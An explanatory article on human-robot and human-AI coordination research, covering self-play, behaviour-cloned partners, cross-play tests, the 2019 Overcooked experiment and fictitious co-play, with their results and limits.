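# Robots trained with simulated human partners, and how they cooperate with real people

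## Why robots are trained with simulated people, and how this can fail

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics that studies robots sharing a task with a person, such as carrying one end of a table or tidying the living room while somebody else does the kitchen. Researchers usually train such a robot in a simulator, where a program called the simulated partner takes the person's place. The robot works with real people only later, in a final test or in use. Some robots trained this way get in people's way or stop working altogether, while others speed people up from the first session.

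A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A household robot's policy might receive a camera image of a person reaching for the mug and output a command to fetch the plate instead. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The robot receives a numerical reward for its actions, and the training program makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator of homes that a robot shares with a virtual person. In it, a tidying robot earned 5 points each time it picked up a wanted object or set one down in the right place. It earned 10 more for finishing the job and lost 5 for colliding with the person.

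Learning by trial and error takes a great many attempts. Puig and colleagues trained the tidying policy for 100 million steps. A policy that only had to find a walking person and follow at a distance of one to two metres needed about 200 million steps, which took roughly four days on four graphics processors. If each step took one second in a real house, 100 million steps would require a volunteer day and night for more than three years. In simulation, 16 homes running in parallel on one graphics processor produced about 1,190 frames a second. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, ran 4,096 copies of a much simpler cooking game at around 30,000 frames a second.

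Training with real people would also put them in danger. At the start of training, a policy acts more or less at random, and even with the finished person-following policy, about half of the test episodes ended in a collision with the virtual person. Besides safety, Puig and colleagues cite cost and the difficulty of scaling up and setting standard tests.

Human data is therefore scarce. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they collected about 18,000 time steps of two people playing together in each kitchen. In one of their training schemes, each agent trained for 5 to 11 million steps.

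### Who plays the person

The easiest simulated partner to produce is the agent itself. In self-play, a copy of the policy being trained controls the partner, so a tidying robot would learn alongside a second robot that has the same habits and takes the householder's place. J(A, B) is the average total reward when policy A controls the robot and policy B controls its partner. Self-play trains policy A to maximize J(A, A), but the household wants a high J(A, H), where H is the person, who is never part of the training.

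Behaviour cloning brings a little real human behaviour into the robot's training. It fits a model to recorded human play to predict the action a person would take in each state. For example, a clone trained on recordings of someone loading a dishwasher might learn that she reaches for the glasses before the plates. The clone can then act as the robot's partner.

Researchers can also build a partner population, a set of different simulated partners. The training program draws one of them for each episode. In the largest scripted population that Puig and colleagues built for tidying two objects, some partners moved one object, some moved both, and some did nothing. Training maximises the average of J(A, B) over all partners B in the set. That average matches J(A, H) only to the extent that the set resembles the people who will use the robot.

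### Why self-play can win at Go and fail at housework

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, even though a program trained only by self-play never plays a human before the match. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this success may not carry over to cooperative tasks. In both trees, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

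The competitive tree is zero-sum, meaning that the human loses whatever the agent gains. The agent plans as if the human will answer each move with the reply that is worst for the agent. Under that assumption, going right earns 3 points, more than going left, so the agent goes right. The human's best reply is then to go left. If she goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of 3.

In the shared-reward tree, both players receive the same reward. They get the best outcome, 8, if the agent goes left and the human then goes right. An agent that expects a perfect partner goes left, because that partner would then go right. If the human goes left instead, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

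The competitive calculation guarantees the agent a minimum reward, while the shared-reward calculation gives only a maximum. Let R(a, b) be the agent's reward when it plays a and the human answers b. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move a whose minimum R(a, b) over all replies b is largest, so it gets at least 3 whatever the human does. In the shared-reward game, it picks the move whose maximum R(a, b) is largest. The pair then gets at most 8, and an unexpected reply may lower the reward but cannot raise it.

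A Go program trained in self-play has practised against an opponent about as strong as itself, and when it later plays a human, the human's mistakes help it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add that in two-player zero-sum games all optimal policies are interchangeable. An unusual style of play therefore does not worsen the program's results, at least against an optimal opponent.

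Housework has the same structure as the shared-reward tree. Suppose going left means taking hold of one end of a heavy table. If the person takes the other end, the table moves and the pair earns 8. If she has gone to fetch the chairs, the robot is left holding its end and the pair earns 1. Suppose the robot could instead have carried chairs by itself for a sure reward of 4, a figure invented for illustration. If the person takes the other end with probability p, choosing the table earns 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, on average. This is more than 4 only when p is above 3/7, about 43%. Training with a partner that always takes the other end sets p to 1, so the robot will reach for the table every time, even if the real person rarely helps.

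The trees show that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues mention that mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. They suggest that the agents were strong enough individually to win without much coordination. By the same reasoning, a robot that tidies well alone may be useful even to someone it coordinates with poorly.

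### Conventions and strangers

In the shared-reward tree the human makes a mistake, but partners can also fail together when neither makes one. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. During self-play training, each pair settles on one side at random. When robots from different pairs meet, they crash half the time, even though each does what worked in training.

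Swerving right is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. For example, walking clockwise round the kitchen table helps a person and a robot only if both do it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives English and French as examples of two conventions for a task that requires talking. It counts two policies as compatible when they earn a high reward together.

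Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a partner never met in training, without practising together first, as when a new robot helps to clear the supper table on the day it is unboxed. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and both earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, and their expected reward is 1/10. If one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1, it is the only one that strangers could agree on, and they get 0.9 for certain if both choose it. Guessing among the other nine gives an expected reward of 1/9, about 0.11. Self-play, which maximises J(A, A), never settles on the odd lever, because a pair that trains together can always agree on one worth 1.

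To measure how far agents depend on their own partner's conventions, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. With household robots, this would mean putting two robots of the same model, each trained in its own simulator, into one kitchen. The cross-play score for policies A and B is the average of J(A, B) and J(B, A), their expected scores with A in the first role and with B in the first role. The gap between this score and the self-play score, which agents earn with their training partners, shows how much performance rested on shared habits. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own, Hu and colleagues found that one self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play.

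### Another convention, or an unfamiliar state

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes of such a gap, apart from poor training: incompatible conventions and unfamiliar states. Conventions are incompatible if, for example, the person walks anticlockwise round the table and the robot clockwise, so they block each other. With unfamiliar states, the person leaves the kitchen in a condition that never arose in training, and the robot takes useless actions even though the task is no harder. Gessler and colleagues saw the second problem when they played with published Overcooked agents in the simplest kitchen. Once a human had put plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

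Their Button Game isolates the effect of unfamiliar states. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, so the players don't need to agree on a code. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

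The same researchers then tried to remove unfamiliar states from Overcooked. They trained ten agents in self-play, but began each training episode from a situation that had come up when two of the ten played together. Different agents never trained together, so they could not form a common convention by practice. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in a kitchen where neither player can make soup alone, from 104 to 44 in one with a long central counter, and from 118 to 71 in a narrow ring-shaped one. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the failure in Overcooked. The ring-shaped kitchen supports this conclusion less well, since 60% of its gap remained, although the cross-play score there doubled, from 96 to 198.

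Zhang and colleagues found the opposite case in a task where two agents must both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. An agent trained in self-play on many placements of the goals did well with new placements, but its score dropped when its partner came from another training run. When both the placements and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a population of partners. Training on many placements had not stopped the agents from forming conventions.

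If a robot fails because it meets unfamiliar states, almost anything that widens its experience should help, including training partners that behave like no human. A robot whose conventions are incompatible with people's needs training partners that follow human conventions, or enough different conventions that it learns to adjust. Carroll and colleagues found that their agents improved after training with a clone of human play, but conceded that the clone might have helped only because its erratic behaviour led the agents into more varied states. They thought this unlikely, partly because planning agents, which work out a plan for any state they find themselves in, showed the same broad pattern of failure.

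### Four levels of test

Claims that a robot "works with new partners" rest on tests that vary widely in strength. The weakest use unseen simulated partners. These include cross-play and the test by Puig and colleagues, who paired each tidying policy with ten virtual collaborators, about a third of them familiar to it from training. Such tests are inexpensive, and one study offers limited support for cross-play. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents from one code base cooperate too easily because they share programming details. Across 11 versions of the code, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, though the researchers tried only one training method in one game.

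Good cross-play scores do not guarantee success with people. Hu and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with 20 members of a board-game club. For the test they picked a self-play agent that had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training. With the club members, it averaged 9.15. An agent trained by the researchers' own method, which pairs the policy with randomly relabelled versions of itself, averaged 15.75.

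Researchers can get closer to testing with people by using a human proxy, a behaviour-cloned model that they keep out of training and use at test time in place of a person. Carroll and colleagues fitted the training partner to one half of their recordings and the proxy to the other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* notes that tests with people are costly and that researchers increasingly use clones instead. But clones copy people only roughly. Those of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck repeating one action until a hand-written rule forced a random move. They also never learn during a game, whereas real players discovered which route the agent kept taking and moved out of its way. A proxy can therefore make an agent look worse than it would with people.

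In human-in-the-loop evaluation, a real person controls the human character in the simulator while the trained policy controls the robot. Carroll and colleagues tested 60 people this way, Puig and colleagues 30, and Zhang and colleagues 73. A real person can adapt, lose patience or try something odd, but neither the person nor the robot acts with a physical body. An Overcooked player chooses from six actions, and in Habitat 3.0 an object within 15 centimetres of the robot's gripper jumps into it.

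Only a test with a real person beside a physical robot includes weight, slips and the risk of injury. In *Cognition to Control* (2026), humanoid robots that had trained with simulated carriers carried loads with a person. The researchers froze the policy and fed it the person's measured movements through the same inputs that had described the simulated carrier. Each task had five trials. On one task, the robots succeeded in all five with the researchers' training method, compared with two with a baseline. Physical tests come closest to the conditions in a home, but with so few trials, chance could have strongly affected the results.

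## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: self-play agents paired with people

Research on training agents to work with people often starts from a 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues. They trained agents by self-play in a cooking game, paired them with people online, and compared them with an agent that had trained with a clone of human play. On average, people earned more points with the clone-trained agent. But Strouse, McKee and colleagues later trained better partners without any human recordings, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Gessler and colleagues attributed most failures between separately trained agents to unfamiliar states.

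### The game and its five kitchens

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version on a grid, with two cooks. The only objects are onions, plates and soups, and the onions and plates never run out. A soup needs three onions in one pot and 20 time steps of cooking. One of the cooks then plates the soup and carries it to the serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. At each time step, a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them, for instance to set an onion on a counter. A game lasts 400 time steps.

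In the 2019 game, both players see the whole kitchen and share one score, and they can't disagree about what to cook because there is only one recipe. The difficulty lies in dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version with tomatoes, in which a person who dislikes onions may cook only tomato soup and a partner that keeps adding onions spoils it.

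Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a scene in which one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person stands near the plates and the finished soup, while the agent is at the unfinished pot. In this kitchen's layout, the pair would do best if the person fetched the onion and the agent served the soup. But the person is probably about to pick up a plate, as most people would with a finished soup beside them. An agent that expects the person to play perfectly also goes for a plate, and nobody fills the pot.

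Each of the five kitchens makes a different part of cooperation hard:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide, although either of them could make soup alone.
- Asymmetric Advantages is the kitchen in the scene above. One player is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soups, so the pair does well if each takes the job that suits their side.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. The players have to travel between its bottom left and top right corners without blocking each other.
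- Forced Coordination removes the risk of collisions, but neither player can serve a soup alone. Each depends on the other's part of the work.
- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle. The players can carry onions all the way round it, but a less obvious strategy is to pass them across.

### Two clones from one set of recordings

To collect human data, Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. A full recording ran for about 1,200 steps, three times the length of a test game. The researchers discarded recordings that stopped early and those of pairs who scored below roughly what one person could reach alone.

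| Kitchen | Recordings left | Lowest score accepted | How most clones played when paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | About like an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | About like an average person |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | About like an average person |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | Much worse |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | Much worse |

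The cut-off for Forced Coordination must rest on some other judgement, since a lone player there scores nothing.

The researchers then randomly divided each kitchen's recordings into two groups. Each recording has two players and so yields two sequences of play, which gave each group roughly 18,000 single-player steps. They fitted one clone, the training partner, to the first group and another, the human proxy, to the second. If several players in the first group liked to wait beside the pot, for example, the training partner might pick up that habit. An agent that learned to exploit the habit would gain nothing from it at test time unless players in the second group shared it.

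Each clone was a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It took in 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the distance to the nearest onion, the position of the other player and the direction the cook was facing, and produced a probability for each of the six actions. The researchers used these numbers instead of a full map of the kitchen to help the clones generalise from so few recordings. The reinforcement learning agents received the full map.

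Carroll and colleagues trained five clones on each group of recordings and picked one per group by hand. They made sure that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because they expected a clone to play somewhat worse than the people it copies. But both clones were fitted by the same method to recordings from the same pool of players. The researchers acknowledge that the training partner probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a real person, so a clone-trained agent had an easier test with the proxy than with real people.

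The last two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, caused problems throughout. Strouse and colleagues, who later trained models to imitate the play in their own recordings, also had more trouble in those two than in the other three.

### The agents

Carroll and colleagues trained their self-play agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. To speed up learning, they gave the agents small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a plate while a soup was cooking. They reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

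The second method, population-based training, trains several agents together and periodically replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest. The population had three agents, and every possible pair practised together in each round. When the training program copied the best agent, it randomly raised or lowered some of the copy's settings, such as its learning rate, by a quarter. The researchers included this method because an agent that has to play well with several partners might cope better with a new one.

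The third agent, a joint planner, did no learning. It searched for a near-optimal plan for both cooks, looking three soups ahead, and carried out only the first step of its own part. After each step, it observed the partner's action and replanned from the resulting state. It could therefore adjust to any unexpected action, but it always assumed that the partner would follow the best plan from then on.

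PPO_BC is the agent that trained with the human clone. The name combines the learning method with the initials of behaviour cloning. Carroll and colleagues made the clone part of the kitchen, so that from the agent's point of view the other cook's movements were just another way in which the kitchen changes, like a soup that finishes cooking. Suppose T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the kitchen goes from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. If BC(b | s) is the clone's probability of choosing b in state s, the agent faces a single-player game in which

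T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b BC(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over the partner's six possible actions. Any single-agent training method then works on T′. If the clone goes clockwise round the ring 70% of the time and anticlockwise 30% (invented figures), the agent encounters both directions in those proportions and learns a route that works well on average.

In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the beginning never learned to cook properly, because the clone delivered soups and both players got the points. So the researchers started with self-play and gradually brought in the clone. In Cramped Room, the clone first appeared after 500,000 steps and was the only partner from 3 million steps on. Forced Coordination didn't need this schedule, because an idle agent there earns no points.

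Carroll and colleagues also tested the clone as an agent, to see whether imitating people is enough to work well with them. A second planner worked like the joint planner but used the clone to predict the partner's next move.

### Results with the human proxy

In the simulated tests, each learning agent played 100 games with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues repeated the training five times. The self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same type, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone that imitated people. PPO_BC did better with the proxy than both types of agent.

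A lower score with the proxy does not by itself prove that a self-play agent coordinates badly, since the proxy is also a worse cook. To separate these effects, the researchers used PPO to train another agent directly with the proxy. This agent learns to maximise the reward it earns with the proxy, which is what the test measures, so its score estimates the upper bound for any partner of that proxy. As an invented example, suppose two self-play agents earn 200 points together, a self-play agent earns 100 with the proxy, and the agent trained with the proxy earns 160. The proxy's weaker cooking then accounts for 40 of the lost points, and the other 60 are due to the self-play agent.

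The upper bound was below the score self-play agents earned with each other but well above their score with the proxy. PPO_BC came closer to the bound but did not reach it. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between the training clone and the proxy. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, however, the agent and the proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the other cook's role in that kitchen, a role the human clone performed better.

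The planners needed so much computation that the researchers could test them in only two kitchens, for 100 steps at a time. They multiplied the resulting scores by four. The joint planner outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell far below the upper bound when it was paired with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the planner's calculations assumed a partner that takes the shortest path without delay, while people play much more slowly.

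A planner that could predict the proxy's moves exactly did well. The planner that predicted them with the training clone often did much worse, because the pair got stuck in loops. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness to keep the calculation manageable, so both cooks always took the same action in the same state. If the planner wrongly predicted that the proxy would step aside, and nothing in the kitchen changed, the planner would keep making the same prediction and the proxy would keep standing still until the game ended with little or no reward.

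PPO_BC was trained with the same imperfect clone and still outperformed self-play agents. The simulated results therefore support training with a rough human model, but not planning with one. However, the loops were partly caused by the missing randomness, and a planner that could handle an unpredictable partner might have escaped them.

### Results with 60 people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent (self-play, population-based or PPO_BC), for one game in each of the five kitchens. If the groups were equal, about 20 people played with each type.

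With human partners, PPO_BC scored higher than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, a person with PPO_BC also scored significantly higher than two people playing together. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between agent types with the remaining variation within each type, gave F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. If the type of agent made no difference, an F this large would occur in about two of every thousand studies. In follow-up comparisons, PPO_BC scored higher than self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

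These figures leave out 41 games, which the researchers removed after inspecting the data by hand. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way. Participants knew they were playing with an AI, and Carroll and colleagues think these players wanted to see how it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the result was weaker (F(2,250) = 4.10). The researchers again report p < .01, but this F corresponds to a p of about .018. The advantage over population-based training remained significant, while the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Excluding these games makes sense for measuring cooperation between willing partners, but a household robot will also meet people who step in front of it to see what it does.

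A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noticed that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly apart in only two kitchens. The overall advantage is thus better established than the advantage in any particular kitchen. Another reviewer worried about learning effects, because everyone had played the kitchens in the same order. This should not favour any of the three agents within a kitchen, since the order was the same for all of them, but it does make kitchens harder to compare, because people had more practice by the later ones.

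The gap between PPO_BC and the other agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people, unlike the proxy, learn during a game how to get good results from an agent. Self-play agents would benefit most from this, since their habits are harder to work with at first than PPO_BC's. PPO_BC was also trained only with partners that don't learn, so it had not learned to take advantage of one that does.

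A second possible reason is that the clone predicts real people less well than it predicts the proxy. This would narrow the gap by lowering PPO_BC's scores, whereas people's adaptation would narrow it by raising the scores of self-play agents. The study's results do not separate the two effects. The sizes of the two gaps are not strictly comparable either. Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study but updated only the simulated results, so the results with people come from the older agents.

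Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each type of agent's assumptions about its partner fit the people in the study. A self-play agent has only ever worked with itself, so it in effect predicts that its partner will act as it would. For each step of the recorded games, the researchers took the probability p that a model assigned to the person's actual action, and averaged −ln p over all steps. On this scale, where lower is better, a probability of one half scores 0.7 and a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. The self-play and population-based agents predicted people poorly, while the clones did reasonably well. The gap was probably larger than the scores show, because the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001. This mostly improved the scores of the self-play and population-based agents, which were most often confident and wrong.

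The quality of the clone may also explain why PPO_BC did better in some kitchens than in others. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, both the clone and the reinforcement learning worked well, and PPO_BC beat the other agents and the human pairs. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, PPO_BC had trained with a clone that was a very poor model of people, and it did less well. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was the reinforcement learning, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues present these explanations as speculation.

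### How the self-play agents failed

The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. During training, the self-play agents learned to use only the top one, but people use both. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver a soup from the top one. PPO_BC used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually relied on one direction of travel for each part of the task. People had no fixed preference, so they often ran into the agent, which kept pushing forward until the person gave way. PPO_BC was more flexible, though not always. When it carried a plate to a pot, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

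In the Cramped Room layout, the agents always delivered soup by going right, then down. They could also have gone down, right and down again, but they stuck to the first path even when a person in the top right corner was blocking it. People noticed this and stayed out of the corner, which was the only reason the pairs then scored well.

Carroll and colleagues saw similar problems with the proxy and with people, but they give no counts, so it is unclear how much each habit lowered the score. Two of the three examples come from kitchens where self-play agents have no trouble with one another. Gessler and colleagues later trained ten self-play agents in the same kitchens and paired agents from different runs, a test known as cross-play. Scores dropped by only 2 points in Cramped Room and not at all in Asymmetric Advantages. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these two kitchens have few high-scoring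 strategies, so separate training runs produce much the same one. A person may still play differently, and cross-play would not have revealed such a problem, because all the agents it pairs may share the habit that gets in a person's way.

Training with the clone did not prevent every failure. When Gessler and colleagues played with the published agents, some agents trained with human data also stalled.

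### Human habits, or simply more variety

Robotics researchers were already familiar with the idea that a robot should not expect perfect partners. A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues objected that many earlier studies had modelled people's imperfect behaviour. Carroll and colleagues agreed that human-robot interaction research had accepted the point, but believed they were the first to examine it for deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks as policies. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and according to its meta-review, all the reviewers rated the contributions highly and expected them to influence the field. The researchers also released their code, which probably helped the work gain influence. One of them writes in a forum post, *Human-AI Collaboration*, that they spent time cleaning up the code so that others would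 work on the problem.

Roboticists often model people as aiming for the best action and sometimes slipping at random. In their reply to the reviewers, which NeurIPS published, Carroll and colleagues argue that this model ignores useful information, because people depart from the best play in systematic ways that an agent could predict. A clone can learn these patterns, and an agent that trains with the clone can prepare for them. For example, if most people reach for a plate as soon as a soup is ready, the agent can learn to fetch an onion instead.

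If this argument is right, PPO_BC did better because its training partner behaved like a person. Carroll and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that the clone helped only by leading PPO_BC into more varied states. In that case, any erratic partner might have done just as well.

The researchers doubted that a lack of robustness fully explained the self-play agents' trouble with people, partly because the joint planner also did worse when paired with the human proxy. Population-based training is also supposed to make agents more robust, but the agents trained that way had the same trouble with people.

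Neither reason is conclusive. The population had only three agents, which shared a network design and practised with each other. Strouse and colleagues point out that in a game with a shared reward, this kind of training pushes agents towards playing alike, so the population may have offered little variety. The planner's result shows that wrong expectations about a partner can hurt performance even when no state is unfamiliar, but not that they were the main problem for the self-play agents. Showing that would have required an agent trained with a partner as erratic as the clone but not fitted to human play.

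A reply in the discussion below *Human-AI Collaboration* gives a reason why training with a variety of partners might not be enough on its own. Two people who have to say the same word, either "Heads" or "Tails", will probably manage it, but nobody can do this reliably with an arbitrary partner. The more kinds of partner an agent has to cope with, the less it can rely on what any one kind will do. Knowledge of people should therefore matter most where several choices are equally good and people tend to favour one of them.

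Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning might recover most of the lost performance if it covered a wide enough range of states. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen and wanted to try a single agent that could work in any kitchen. That agent would encounter far more states and might have to learn general ways of coordinating that people also use. Other researchers have since tested this idea.

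## Fictitious co-play: training with many different simulated partners

The 2019 experiment left open whether training partners have to play like people or only have to differ from one another. Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent only with varied self-play partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. In a test with 114 people, it scored higher than an agent trained with a clone of human play. Researchers have since looked for better ways to vary simulated partners, and some now doubt that variety is enough.

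### How the algorithm works

Fictitious co-play has two stages. In the first, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents in self-play, each in its own run and without contact with the others. The agents had the same network design and learning method and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Each run lasted a billion steps, and the training program saved a copy of the agent every 10 million. The researchers kept three copies from each run:

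- the untrained agent from the very start, which acts more or less at random
- the copy whose score came closest to half the final score
- the finished agent

The training population had 96 simulated partners of low, medium and high skill. The weaker partners needed no extra training, because every agent passes through those skill levels as it learns.

In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn from this population of 96, each equally likely to be chosen. The training program updates only the new agent's network, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. In population play, by contrast, all the agents in a group learn together in random pairs and tend to end up playing alike.

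Partners trained from different random seeds are meant to follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring-shaped kitchen. The versions saved during training add different levels of skill, because the agent may also meet people new to the game, who may dawdle or leave plates in odd places. The new agent's network includes a memory, so it can in principle tell from a partner's first moves what kind of partner it has.

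### What seeds and saved versions contribute

To find out which kind of variety among training partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained more agents with some of that variety removed or added. They tested each agent with a clone of human play, a mixed set of 60 new self-play agents, and untrained agents. The table gives the average number of soups per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

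| Training partners | With the human clone | With the mixed self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seeds, three versions of each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 seeds, finished version only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 seeds, finished version only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 32 seeds, three versions of each, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

When the weaker versions of the partners were left out of training, deliveries with the human clone fell by more than half. Varying the partners' network design partly offset this drop, but it didn't help when the weaker versions were included.

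The number of seeds mattered less. With all three versions of each partner, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the human clone after training with 4 seeds, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. The gains then levelled off, with 10.4 soups for 64 seeds and 10.8 for 128. The standard deviation between training runs was about half a soup. Training with four seeds in three versions, only 12 partners in total, prepared the agent far better than training with 32 finished partners. The researchers did not report a test with a single seed, so it is unclear how much the first few conventions contribute.

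This pattern agrees with Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar states cause most failures in Overcooked. An untrained partner follows no convention that an agent could learn, but training with one can still teach the agent to carry on alone and to cope with a disordered kitchen. However, Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, and a half-trained partner may already have the beginnings of a convention, so the comparison does not show which version helped.

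### The test with 114 people

For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The game used the five kitchens from the 2019 experiment, with tomatoes in place of onions. They tested the fictitious co-play agent alongside a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together, a clone-trained agent modelled on PPO_BC, and the agent that had trained only with finished partners.

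Each person played 20 one-minute games. They played four in each kitchen, each with a different kind of agent. After every second game, they rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned a bonus of 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, which implies about 67 dishes per person, or 3.4 per game across all the agents.

People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other. The t value, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, was 7.8 against the clone-trained agent, 8.2 against population play and 12.3 against self-play (p < .001 for each). The agent did at least about as well as the others in every kitchen. It also beat the agent that had trained only with finished partners (t = 14.4), so training with weaker versions as well was important for playing with people, as it was for playing with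 simulated partners.

Participants' stated preferences showed the same pattern, but less strongly. They preferred the fictitious co-play agent to self-play (p < .001), population play (p = .011) and the clone-trained agent (p = .047), although in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes favoured another partner. They also preferred the clone-trained agent to population play (p = .003), even though the two did not differ significantly in deliveries, so their preferences apparently depended on more than the score.

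The recorded games suggest what that might be. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People scored 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11. All the other agents strongly favoured a single pot, as Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents do. The fictitious co-play agent also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because people blocked it less. One participant said that some partners knew to go around, while others got stuck until the person moved.

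### How much human data the method saves

An agent can become a good Overcooked partner without training with a model of a person. This weakens the case that PPO_BC succeeded because its training partner had human habits, since variety alone did better. However, the agents in the 2021 study also differed in how many partners they had: the clone-trained agent had one, with one level of skill, and the fictitious co-play agent had 96. The clone was also trained on less data than the one in the 2019 study, because Strouse and colleagues collected only five recordings per kitchen and split them between two clones. As far as the researchers could tell, these later clones performed no worse. A fairer comparison would train one agent with many self-play partners and another with many clones. Strouse and colleagues mention earlier work in which training with several clones made an agent more robust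 than training with one, and they propose combining the two approaches.

Human recordings also played a small part in developing the method. Before the human study, the researchers used the clone of human play to compare versions of their agent. They chose 32 seeds because the score with the clone stopped rising at that number. Someone without recordings would have to choose the population size another way.

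All 96 partners were trained for the same reward. They differ in how they make soup and how well they do it, but they all have the same goal. None of them represents a person who wants, for example, the plates left alone. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners where the programmed reward does not match how people approach the task. They also expect that more complex games could need an unrealistically large population, because different seeds produce different behaviour only by chance.

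### Making partners differ on purpose

One way to leave less to chance is to pay partners for doing what the rest of the population rarely does. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, average the action probabilities of all partners in a given state s and call the result the mean policy, π̄. They then add a bonus for the entropy of this mean policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the possible actions a:

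H(π̄) = −Σ_a π̄(a | s) ln π̄(a | s).

The entropy at a certain spot is 0 if every partner turns left there, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half of them always turn left and the other half always turn right. In training, each partner receives the game reward plus a bonus of −α ln π̄(a | s) for its action, where π̄(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, averaged over the population, and α scales the bonus. When the population turns left 90% of the time, −ln π̄ is 0.11 for turning left and 2.30 for turning right.

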